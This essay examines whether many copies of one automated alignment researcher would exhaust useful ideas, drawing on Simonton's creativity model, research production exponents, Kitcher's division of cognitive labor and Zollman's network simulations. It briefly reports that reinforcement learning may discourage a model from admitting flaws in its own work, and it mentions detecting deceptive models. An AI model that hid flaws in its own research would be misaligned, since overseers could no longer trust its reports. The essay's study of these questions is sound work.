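# Would many copies of one AI researcher run out of useful ideas in alignment research?

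## What it would mean for copies of one researcher to run out of ideas

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. It includes work on how to oversee systems that may outsmart their overseers, how to make models honest, how models behave in unfamiliar situations, and what goes on inside them, which is called interpretability. The field is small. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, puts the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk at roughly 100 when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model and six times that in 2025.

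AI companies hope to make up the shortfall with AI. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team announced that it would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team has since broken up, but OpenAI has kept the goal. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could also work on alignment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic have already built an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* calls this agent an automated alignment researcher, or AAR.

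An AAR is cheap, and a lab can start as many as its computers can run. Wen and colleagues spent about $22 per AAR-hour, including computing, and describe running thousands in parallel to compress months of human research into hours. All of them would run from one model, so the plan depends on whether the thousandth copy adds anything the first ten did not.

How easily anyone could tell that the copies had run out of ideas also depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests starting with work that experiments or formal methods can check, then using a great deal of it to help automate the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research. When a program can score the work, a team short of ideas will stop improving its scores. Conceptual work has no such score, so a team could go on producing plausible papers long after it had stopped contributing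 anything.

### What copies share and where they differ

Copies here are agents that run on the same model weights, which are the numbers set during training. The weights hold what the model has learned, including its knowledge, its skills and its taste, meaning a steady tendency to rate some approaches as more promising than others. Copies also share the model's blind spots. If the model almost never produces a certain kind of idea, adding copies will do little to produce it.

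Copies of a model share the same weights, but everything else can vary. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own isolated workspace, with a forum for sharing findings. The experimenters pointed each copy in a different direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Copies can also have different tools or different memories of what they have tried. Even with identical instructions, they will not write identical text, because the software picks each word at random according to probabilities the model assigns.

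Random sampling gives less variety than one might expect. If a model starts with the same family of methods 60% of the time, five or six out of nine copies will start with it, and so will about 600 out of a thousand.

A pessimist about how different copies can become would argue that each human scientist learns from a small, personal selection of what people have written, whereas copies all learned from the same enormous body of text, so a thousand of them amount to one researcher with a great many hours. An optimist would answer that this text contains the thinking of millions of people, and that the right instructions could draw out different parts of it. Early evidence partly supports both views. Anthropic found that copies without assigned directions quickly settled on similar ideas, while even vague starting points made them much more productive. The model seems capable of more variety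 than it shows by default.

### Three failures that look alike

A researcher's productive niche is the set of problems and approaches on which that researcher, human or AI, can find valuable new results. The niche depends on the researcher as much as on the subject, so someone with different training may find many new results on a problem where another researcher can find none.

**Exhaustion** is the state in which further work inside the niche yields few new valuable results. For example, some AARs might be good at designing training data to make a model less sycophantic, meaning less prone to agree with users who are wrong. After several hundred training-data recipes, they would have found the easy improvements, and the remaining sycophancy would have a cause that no recipe of this kind addresses. These AARs would then stop making progress, though someone who knew how to edit the model's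 internal representations might still make some.

**Duplication** is effort wasted because copies do the same work at the same time. Suppose ten copies are asked how to detect a deceptive model, and all ten train the same simple classifier on the model's internal activity. Nine of them have wasted their effort, even though many ideas in that area may remain untried. But copies that share a method aren't necessarily duplicating work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports that 98% of the methods AARs proposed against sycophancy used one published technique, yet the variants differed and the scores kept rising.

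**Entrenchment** means staying with an approach because of past commitment to it, after better options are available. It does most harm inside a fruitless programme, a line of work with shared assumptions and methods that continues to take up effort without producing results that matter to its goal. Suppose a team builds a lie detector and tests it on conversations in which researchers had instructed a model to lie. The detector improves on this test every week but never catches a model that lies unprompted. Another group publishes a test that would reveal the problem, but the team keeps using the old one because all its code and notes are about that test. Alzheimer's research may be a large example from human science. According to Transformer, a 2006 paper with signs of fraud helped keep the field on one hypothesis about amyloid proteins for nearly 20 years.

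In all these cases a manager sees less value per copy, but the remedies differ. Assigning separate directions fixes duplication but not an empty niche, which requires a different model, a different problem or a human with other skills. To test for entrenchment, the manager can start a fresh copy with no record of the earlier work and see what it chooses to work on. If it chooses something else, past commitment was probably the problem.

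If a fresh copy chooses the same fruitless programme again, the fault lies in the taste that all the copies share, not in commitment to the programme, since the fresh copy has none. Wiping the copies' memories will not change that taste. This problem rarely arises with people, because a newcomer to a field does not have the founder's exact judgement.

Running out of ideas is also a more pressing problem for copies than for a person. Many scientists probably retire with good ideas left over, but a thousand copies that divided their work perfectly would finish a 40-year career's worth in about two weeks.

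### Soares's argument that alignment researchers do not stack

Human alignment researchers have usually complained of nearly the opposite problem. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, argued in 2023 that skilled alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that quadrupling the team would not let them finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he saw each person with real vision pursue a new direction. The research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known figures, gained nothing from each other, and later arrivals did not speed up either programme. Soares guessed that good assistants and operational support might double one visionary's pace. He had also tried several ways to get capable leaders to push in one direction, and had failed.

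The explanation was that the space of possible approaches is huge, few people can make progress in it without an intuition to guide them, and each new intuition is likely to lead somewhere new. Soares thought this was healthy and normal for a young field. But it can mean that adding researchers doesn't bring a solution sooner. Suppose every vision would succeed, but only after 30 years of study along its own path. The solution would then arrive 30 years after the first visionary began, however many others had joined since.

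Soares called this model crappy, and the best reply goes after its fixed 30 years. Suppose instead that each vision has the same small chance of success every year, with an average wait of 30 years. With *n* independent visions under way, the average wait for the first success is 30/*n* years. Ten visionaries who never speak to one another need three years on average, exactly as if they had stacked perfectly. Reality presumably lies between the two cases. If every vision needs at least *d* years of unavoidable serial work, followed by a random wait that averages *m* years, the first success comes on average after

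*d* + *m*/*n* years.

With *d* = 10 and *m* = 20, ten visions reduce the wait from 30 years to 12, and a hundred reduce it to 10.2. Adding more visions after that hardly shortens the wait.

Other replies don't dispute the arithmetic. Most directions may lead nowhere, but if nobody can tell which ones until someone has looked, it helps to have more people looking. Failed visions also teach later researchers about the problem. The lack of stacking may be partly due to a community that likes to reinvent things, whereas an academic journal would have forced its authors to build on earlier work. Soares bases his claim on personal observation of a handful of people, so he cannot rule this out.

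Human visionaries' efforts fail to combine because their intuitions differ, but copies of one visionary would have the same intuitions. A hundred copies would agree on what the problem is and what an answer would look like, and any of them could pick up another's half-finished work. Their efforts might combine far better than people's do. But as the research group Epoch AI stresses, extra AI researchers help only as far as the work can run in parallel. Economists express this limit with a parallel exponent, a number that is below 1 when added researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

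The *n* in the formula counts independent visions, so a hundred copies with one vision have *n* = 1. They can pursue that vision faster by dividing the labour, but they lose the chance that one of them might be right where the others are wrong. Suppose each direction has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. Twenty researchers pursuing 20 directions have a 64% chance that at least one works, compared with 14% if they pursue only three.

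Whether that trade is a bad one depends on what alignment research is short of. Wen and colleagues hold that the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. If so, copies that stack are what it needs, and their narrowness will matter little until the directions run low. In Soares's view, the field is short of people with an intuition worth following, and adding researchers to the existing visions helps much less. Copies have the advantage of speed on either view. An agent that thinks ten times as fast as a person could cover 30 years of pure thought in three without any stacking, though experiments that take a month would still take a month.

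### How an AAR's working life differs from a human career

Most of what we know about researchers running out of ideas or sticking to the ones they have comes from humans, whose careers have features that an AAR may lack.

| A human career | A team of copies |
|---|---|
| Biological ageing | Fixed weights, with the same abilities in the last session as in the first |
| Experience that builds up and cannot be erased | Fresh sessions, with memory files that a lab can edit or delete |
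| Steady contact with new work in the field | A training cutoff, after which new work arrives only through search or instructions |
| A reputation tied to past positions | No career to protect, though training may instil a similar defensiveness |
| Rivals with other training and other tastes | Other copies with the same blind spots, unless the lab brings in people or different models |
| Retirement and death | Replacement by a new model |

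An AAR has no chair or prize to lose, but it may still hold on to a bad idea, as a professor protecting a reputation might. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, discourages the model from pointing out flaws in its own work.

The analogy with a human researcher is weakest on memory. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, every iteration was a fresh session, and an AAR's only record of its past was a file of what it had tried and how each attempt had scored. Much of its commitment to an approach is therefore stored as text, which a lab can delete in a second, whereas nobody can erase a scientist's commitment to a theory after 20 years of work on it. But deleting the file also deletes the record of dead ends, so the next copy may explore them all again.

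New models replace old ones quickly. Wen and colleagues published work using Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, and by August Chen and colleagues were using Opus 4.8. A model used for only a few months may never exhaust the ideas within its reach, unless thousands of copies are working through them. It is harder to say how much its successor's ideas will differ. Transformer warns that models that help shape the next generation will pass on their blind spots, which would make the new model's ideas less independent of the old one's.

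Some evidence suggests that judgement changes between models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test on 129 moments at which a human researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Shown only the work up to that point, the company's best model of November 2025 proposed a better next step than the human's 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This does not show that models have better judgement than people in general, because the test used moments where the human had gone wrong and another copy of Claude did the judging. Anthropic still considers humans better at knowing when an approach is a dead end.

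Humans could in principle be the missing rivals, but a large team of copies would write more than they could read. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, about ten thousand times what 1,000 full-time reviewers could read.

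## Mathematical models of a limited stock of ideas

How soon a team of copies runs short of ideas depends on how many it can find and how quickly it uses them up. Psychologists and economists have written equations for both, but the equations were meant for people, so only some of their assumptions apply to copies.

### A career as a stock that runs down

The best-known model of one person's ideas comes from Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis. Hambrick (1998) summarises Simonton's 1997 version. In this model, creators combine what they know into new ideas, and they can't tell beforehand which combinations will prove useful. Simonton assumes that each creator starts with a fixed number of workable ideas, the initial potential *m*. Each idea is either undiscovered (*x*), discovered but not yet developed (*y*) or finished (*z*), so *m* = *x* + *y* + *z*.

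The creator discovers ideas at a yearly rate *a*, in proportion to how many are left, and turns the notebook into finished work at a yearly rate *b*, in proportion to how many ideas it holds. If *t* counts the years since the career began,

d*x*/d*t* = −*ax*,  d*y*/d*t* = *ax* − *by*,  d*z*/d*t* = *by*.

The undiscovered stock then shrinks as *m*e^(−*at*), and yearly output is

*p*(*t*) = [*abm*/(*b* − *a*)] (e^(−*at*) − e^(−*bt*)).

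Output starts at zero because the notebook is empty. It rises while the notebook fills, then falls once too little is left to discover.

With *a* = 0.04, *b* = 0.05 and *m* = 305, output peaks after ln(*b*/*a*)/(*b* − *a*) ≈ 22 years, at about 5 works a year. A career that never ended would produce 305 works. According to UC Davis' *Piqued About Your Creative Peak in Life?*, older people in Simonton's model produce at about half their peak rate, but still faster than in their first decade. These values fit that account, with output in year 60 at half the peak and 29 works in the sixth decade, compared with 23 in the first.

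A creator who retires after 40 years has finished only 162 of the 305 works, with another 81 ideas in the notebook and 62 undiscovered. Someone with a strictly limited stock of ideas may therefore never notice the limit.

### The same stock in the hands of 100 copies

Applying Simonton's model to AI copies is only an illustration, because he did not write it for AI. If 100 copies each work at human speed, share one notebook, and can reach only the same 305 ideas, both rates rise a hundredfold and the total stays at 305. Output peaks after about 81 days. The team finishes 285 works in its first year and about 19 in its second. If each copy instead had 305 ideas that no other copy had, the team would eventually finish 30,500 works.

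The dates are optimistic, since they ignore experiments that have to run one after another and copies that develop the same idea. The totals depend only on the overlap between the copies' stocks. If all copies have a share *s* of their ideas in common and the rest are unique to each copy, the total is

305 × [*s* + 100(1 − *s*)].

With 90% overlap, the team finishes about 3,300 works, eleven times as many as with a fully shared stock. Even with 99% overlap, it finishes about 600. When there are many copies, a small fraction of unique ideas adds many finished works, provided that those ideas are more than rewordings of the common ones.

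In Simonton's account, a creator's potential depends on how much they know and how richly that knowledge connects. The copies share both. Giving them different instructions helps them get through their shared stock of ideas with less duplication, but doesn't enlarge it. Different reading, different experimental results or further training could enlarge it, because they give one copy something the others lack.

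In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) expects further training to matter most in the long run. Today's copies think far more alike than the members of a human team of the same size, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But neural networks are much easier to reshape than brains, so Trammell thinks AI teams should eventually become more varied than human ones.

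Simonton also fixes the stock at the start of the career, whereas real results often lead to new questions. If each finished work adds *q* workable ideas to the stock on average, the total becomes *m*/(1 − *q*). An initial stock of 305 ideas then yields 610 works with *q* = 0.5 and 3,050 with *q* = 0.9, and it never runs out with *q* = 1. In alignment research, *q* probably varies a great deal. An interpretability result that reveals an unknown mechanism inside a model may lead to dozens of studies, while yet another recipe for training data may lead only to one more recipe. A new question adds to the stock only if the copies can work on it.

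### Does the curve show that people run out of ideas?

A rise and fall in output is weak evidence for a shrinking stock of ideas. Hambrick reports that polynomials, which contain no theory of creativity, can fit the data as well as Simonton's formula. Simonton replies that *a* and *b* in his formula, unlike a polynomial's coefficients, describe mental processes and should differ between fields in sensible ways. For example, poets should have and finish ideas faster than novelists.

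The model also implies that time since the start of a career matters more than age. Scientific American reports that people who start late also peak late. This pattern counts against a purely biological decline, but it would also appear if people spent their first 20 years acquiring skills, a reputation and a laboratory, and the next 20 running the laboratory.

Simple algebra shows how little the shape can settle. Imagine someone who has no limit on ideas at all. Their skill approaches its ceiling in proportion to 1 − e^(−0.01*t*), while their energy declines in proportion to e^(−0.04*t*). If output is skill times energy, it is proportional to

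e^(−0.04*t*) × (1 − e^(−0.01*t*)) = e^(−0.04*t*) − e^(−0.05*t*),

which is exactly Simonton's curve. Skill that grows this slowly may be implausible, but no record of yearly output could tell the two explanations apart. The formula also gives the same curve if *a* and *b* trade places, so it can't reveal whether discovering ideas or finishing them is the slower step.

Psychonomic Society's *The early shining bird flies longer* compares the development of basketball players with Simonton's curve. Their careers also rise and fall, but presumably nobody thinks players decline because they have used up a limited stock of ideas.

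Copies would escape a decline caused by tiredness or administrative duties, but not one caused by a shrinking stock of ideas. Hambrick warns that averaging many careers can produce a curve that none of them followed, so the records of individual careers are a better test.

Simonton also assumes that the ratio of major works to total output stays constant through a career, so the last works are as likely to be important as the first. He calls this the equal-odds rule. It makes sense if creators can't predict which ideas will succeed, but critics object that people pursue goals and choose between ideas. Researchers with good taste would try their most promising ideas first, so the value of their work would fall well before the number of papers did.

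In *On The Relationship Between Idea-Quantity and Idea-Quality During Ideation*, Reinig and Briggs (2008) question the belief that more ideas always bring more good ones. A problem may have only a few good solutions, and people tend to keep thinking along the lines they began with.

### Drawing the same idea twice

Simonton's notebook contains no duplicates. A simpler model shows what happens when copies propose ideas without knowing what the others have proposed. Let there be *K* ideas, all equally likely, and let each attempt draw one at random. One draw misses a given idea with probability 1 − 1/*K*, and *N* draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*K*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*N*/*K*). The expected number of different ideas is therefore about

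*K*(1 − e^(−*N*/*K*)).

With *K* = 1,000, the first 100 draws yield about 95 different ideas, 1,000 draws yield about 632, and 5,000 yield about 993. The chance that the next draw is a new idea falls to 37% after 1,000 draws and to 0.7% after 5,000. If each draw took one AAR-hour, at the $22 Wen and colleagues reported, a new idea would cost $22 at the start and about $3,300 after 5,000 draws. Copies that kept a complete shared record and reliably avoided everything on it would need only 1,000 draws to find all 1,000 ideas.

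Real models are more likely to produce some ideas than others. If idea *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of different ideas after *N* draws is the sum of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*N* over all ideas. Suppose the 100 most likely ideas split 90% of the probability equally, and the other 900 split the remaining 10% equally. Then 1,000 draws find about 195 different ideas, compared with 632 if all 1,000 ideas were equally likely, and 5,000 draws find about 484 instead of 993. The team soon finds all of the 100 most likely ideas, and after that about 90% of draws repeat one of them.

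Unequal odds can also lead a lab to underestimate how many ideas are left. Hambrick notes that nobody can know a creator's potential in advance. A lab can, however, estimate a model's potential by running copies cheaply and counting how often they repeat ideas. In the example with 100 favourites, the first 100 draws would produce about 69 different ideas. A lab that assumed equal odds would conclude that the model had about 130 ideas in total, when it had 1,000.

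That mistake can be fixed, because anyone who can get the model to propose its less common ideas can obtain the other 870. But ideas with a probability of practically zero remain unavailable, even with a complete record of past attempts.

### The research production function

Economists do not count single ideas. They usually assume that the yearly advance of technology is proportional to

*S*^λ *A*^φ,

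where *A* is the level of technology so far and *S* is the number of researchers. The parallel exponent λ allows for duplication and for the trouble people have in working side by side, which economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At λ = 0.5, 100 copies count as 10 researchers, because 100^0.5 = 10. At λ = 0.75 they count as about 32.

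The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is below 1, a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. Many papers write β for 1 − φ, so a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Duplication and exhaustion therefore have separate exponents. In this equation, unlike in Simonton's, ideas get harder to find but never run out completely.

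The standard evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. It found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the same pattern in agriculture and drug development. AI research has also had easy gains that a lab can make only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data.

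The value of λ is much harder to estimate from historical data because, as Tadepalli shows, growth rates determine only the ratio of the exponents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75, an assumption taken from Bloom and colleagues, and β = 2.4. With these values, if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4%/2.4 = 1.25% a year. λ = 0.5 with β = 1.6 gives the same rate, and so does λ = 1 with β = 3.2. All three pairs would therefore fit the past equally well. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would at first speed up 32 times with the first pair, 10 times with the second and 100 times with the third.

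If AI does all the research and each advance allows a lab to run more AI researchers, progress accelerates when the ratio λ/β, usually written *r*, is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency gains is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. These estimates are relevant to whether progress can sustain itself, but they don't measure how much a lab's next hundred copies would add this month.

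### The values that forecasters use

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate in *Takeoff Forecast* that 30 times as many researchers working in parallel would make progress 3 times as fast, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6. This implies that the exponent λ is about 0.32, with a range of 0.12 to 0.53. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, uses this estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached it by brainstorming what the extra researchers could do when computing power for experiments is scarce, such as stopping uninformative experiments early and designing the others more carefully.

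Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjust their estimate for the blind spots that copies share. They "wildly guess" that these multiply the speed of research by between 0.28 and 0.95. At the low end, the threefold speedup from 30 times the labour would disappear, and research would be slightly slower than before (3 × 0.28 = 0.84). For AI that only writes the code for experiments, they expect a loss of at most 20%. Their reasoning suggests that a lack of variety slows research most when copies also choose what to investigate.

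Forethought, a research nonprofit, uses a higher λ but reaches a similar answer. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) set λ at 0.6 and assume that research labour accounts for half of progress in AI software and computing power for experiments accounts for the rest. Since they hold computing power constant, the exponent on the number of researchers falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Having 30 times as many researchers then makes progress 2.8 times as fast, whereas making each researcher think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, because a faster thinker does not duplicate anyone's work. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for λ.

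Epoch AI's model of automation, *GATE* (2025), relates progress to spending on research rather than to the number of researchers. Its documentation sets λ to 0.4 in one calculation and 0.14 in another. A hundredfold increase in spending has the effect of a sixfold increase at the higher value and not quite a twofold one at the lower.

| Forecast | Exponent | Effect of 100 times the input | Basis |
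|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 32 times | Assumption taken from Bloom and colleagues |
| Davidson and Houlden, labour alone | 0.6 | 16 times | Judgement |
| Davidson and Houlden, with fixed computing power | 0.3 | 4 times | Judgement |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, before the loss of variety | 0.32 | 4.4 times | Brainstorming |
| *GATE* | 0.4 or 0.14 | 6.3 or 1.9 times | Two values in its documentation |

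The exponents of about 0.3 already include the effect of a shortage of computing power for experiments, so they cannot be compared directly with the 0.6 and 0.75.

More recent work has not closed the gap. Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, co-wrote a paper on AI-driven research and describe its parameter estimates as very loose and a first draft. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also notes that good estimates of the returns to research effort at the frontier of AI are hard to get. All this work concerns making AI more capable, and alignment research could have a different λ, particularly where nobody can score the results.

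### Whether a human value suits copies

Even a perfect estimate of λ for people might be wrong for copies. Human researchers duplicate some of each other's work despite having different training and tastes. Copies share both, so they should duplicate more, which lowers λ. But people also lose time to meetings, secrecy and teaching newcomers. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same knowledge of a project and share code and experiment logs without any onboarding, which raises λ. No one has measured which effect is larger.

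Many forecasts don't account for the similarity of copies' ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for example, adds AI labour to human labour in its equations, as if each AI researcher were another person who thinks independently.

λ is probably not constant. In the model of random draws with 1,000 equally likely ideas, going from 100 copies with one draw each to 200 raises the number of distinct ideas found from 95 to 181, a λ of 0.93. Going from 1,000 copies to 2,000 raises it from 632 to 865, a λ of 0.45. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 adds about seven ideas, a λ of 0.01. A lab that measured λ with 100 copies would therefore badly overestimate how many ideas 10,000 would find.

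Trammell reaches the same conclusion by considering work that must happen in sequence. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. So there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use at any given time. Better tools, which for Trammell include systems that coordinate teams of AI agents, raise the limit, but developing them also takes research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes an alternative equation with steeply diminishing returns, in which progress depends on the logarithm of *S*. Under that equation, increasing the number of researchers from 1,000 to 100,000 speeds up progress by only two thirds.

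Tadepalli has a more basic objection to counting researchers. Representing them with a single number *S* implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and assumes that good research needs both. Improvements in efficiency then have the same effect as adding AI researchers, while improvements in capability increase the range of tasks they can do.

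This is close to a mathematical version of a productive niche. If AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited copies would raise research capacity at most about sixfold under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can substitute for another, even with no duplication. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, the limit is about 62-fold. A lab near that limit would gain more from a model that can do new kinds of work than from more copies of its current model.

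Trammell proposes measuring the returns to parallel work directly by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Every team would start from the same point, so the comparison would separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Repeating the experiment with teams drawn from several different models would also show how much of that inefficiency comes from the agents being copies.

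## Models of how a research group should divide its effort

The parallel exponent treats a research group as a single quantity of labour. It leaves out how the group chooses to divide its researchers between the approach that looks best and its rivals. Philosophers of science have been modelling this choice for decades. Some of their models suit copies well because they start with researchers who all judge the evidence in the same way.

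### A better programme and a worse one

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a country whose chemists all want to know the structure of one important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives each chemist a better chance, so everyone uses it. But only model-building could have revealed this structure, and the chemists never find it. None of them chose badly, yet a ruler who could assign their projects would have had some of them build models.

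Kitcher's real examples include continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no available force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept defending the idea. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them, even if they were being unreasonable.

Some numbers show how much a group can gain by dividing. Suppose exactly one of two research programmes is right, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If *n* workers pursue the right one, they crack it with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/3), so each extra worker helps less than the one before. Workers on the wrong programme achieve nothing. With *n* of ten workers on A and the rest on B, the chance of success is

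0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/3)) + 0.4(1 − e^(−(10−*n*)/3)).

Ten workers on A succeed about 58% of the time, while six on A and four on B succeed about 81% of the time. The tenth worker on A raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point, whereas the first worker on B raises it by eleven.

Kitcher derives a general rule for this kind of curve. If *N* workers face programmes with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *k* measures how quickly the programmes respond to labour (1/3 in the example), the best number to put on the first is

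*N*/2 + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/(2*k*).

In the example, the best number of workers to assign to A is 5.6. With 100 workers it is 50.6, so a large team should split almost evenly even though A is clearly more likely to be right. A team of ten should assign at least one worker to B unless A is more than 20 times as likely as B to be right.

### What would spread researchers who do not compete

Kitcher argues that ambition leads some people to work on B. Suppose the first team to succeed wins a prize, and each member of that team has an equal chance of collecting it. With all ten people on A, each has a 5.8% chance of the prize, but someone who moves to B alone has an 11.3% chance. People keep moving until seven are on A and three are on B, when nobody can gain by switching. The ten then have a 79% chance of success as a whole, almost as high as under the best division.

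Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, extends this argument to the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. The custom allocates researchers efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that the custom also discourages researchers from repeating one another's experiments, so its efficiency depends on first findings being reliable.

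Rivalry can also keep everyone on one programme when the group would be more likely to succeed if it split. Kitcher gives a formula for programmes that need a critical mass of workers. Suppose that, under this formula, five workers are enough to realise the full promise of either programme, but one worker realises only a tenth of it. A group of ten that split evenly would be certain to succeed. But if all ten start on A, each has a 6% chance of the prize, and someone who left for B alone would have only 4%, so nobody leaves. If two people moved together, each would have 7%, and others would follow until the group was split six and four, with a 96% chance of success. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors help because they can move a whole team at once.

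Copies have no careers, so a lab that wanted them to behave like rivals would have to simulate a prize to compete for. In Kitcher's model, scientists switch approaches one at a time, and each can see what the others are working on. But ten identical copies that look at the same situation at the same moment will tend to reach the same conclusion, so if they all start on approach A, they may all switch to approach B.

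Identical copies can split between the programmes if each chooses at random. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, note that a population with a mixture of strategies is equivalent to a population of identical agents who each pick a strategy at random. If each of ten copies picks A with probability 60% and B otherwise, the team succeeds 79% of the time on average, the same as the rivals. But the copies have to use something like a weighted coin, because a copy that picks the programme it considers better will pick A nearly every time. If each copy picks A 95% of the time, the team succeeds only 63% of the time.

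### What a coordinator would need to know

A central coordinator, whether a person or a program, could instead assign six copies to A and four to B directly. Something similar happens among humans. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) argues that institutions inside and outside science, as well as rivalry between researchers, help divide the work.

The coordinator needs only a rough idea of the odds. If it thought A had a 90% chance, it would send eight copies there, and the team would still succeed 75% of the time. If it knew nothing about the odds and split the team evenly, the team would succeed 81% of the time. The team does much worse if the coordinator dismisses B altogether. If it put B's chance at 2%, it would send no copies there, and the team's success rate would fall back to 58%. If the coordinator is another copy of the same model, it will probably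 share whatever misjudgement made the workers neglect B.

The best division also depends on how much each extra worker improves a programme's chance of success. If both programmes were ten times as hard, so that *n* workers on the right one succeeded with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/30), the team should not split. Putting all ten workers on A would succeed 17% of the time, compared with 16% for putting six on A and four on the other programme. Copies make labour plentiful, which favours splitting. But computing power for experiments may still be scarce, and a lab with enough for only one large experiment should probably use it on the better programme.

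Programmes can also fail together. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* recommends a portfolio of projects because the outcome of each is uncertain, but points out that similar researchers often choose projects whose risks are highly correlated. For example, two ways of catching deceptive models might look different but both depend on the model's written reasoning being honest. If it isn't, both fail, so a coordinator would be wrong to count them as separate bets.

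In the molecule example, Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. He uses a different calculation for rival theories. Suppose the favoured theory has a 60% chance of being true and its rival 40%. If pursuing only the favoured theory gains a value *u* when it is true and loses *u* when it is false, the average gain is 0.2*u*. Dividing the group may settle the dispute, if one theory overcomes its problems while the other gets a fair chance and does not. If dividing settles the dispute half the time, and settling it is worth half of *u*, the average gain is 0.25*u*, so dividing is better. Kitcher makes what he calls a "very optimistic assumption", that only a correct theory can overcome all its problems. This assumption is least safe in conceptual alignment research, where a team of copies could explain away every objection to a false theory and be convinced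 by its own explanations.

### When sharing results ends a search too early

A team that divides its effort well may not stay divided once its members share results. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example with four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists try the new treatment. It is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which happens 16% of the time in this example. When all four share their results, the probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They all now prefer the old treatment, so they learn nothing more about the new one and never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have tried the new treatment again.

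Zollman then simulates larger groups, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each researcher repeatedly uses whichever treatment they believe is better and updates that belief from their own results and those of the researchers they are linked to. Zollman found that groups in a ring, where each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, because a run of bad luck affects only nearby researchers. The rings also took much longer, because good results spread slowly too.

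*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of parameter values. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. For groups of ten who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. At Zollman's 50.1%, 100 fully connected researchers found the better treatment in 99.1% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while a ring of 100 found it in every run but took 1,977.

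A team of hundreds of copies with plenty of data would therefore lose much time by withholding results and gain almost nothing. A few copies running small, noisy experiments could gain more from withholding results. Even for such groups, Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have researchers keep testing both options after one looks worse, or demand more data before dropping either.

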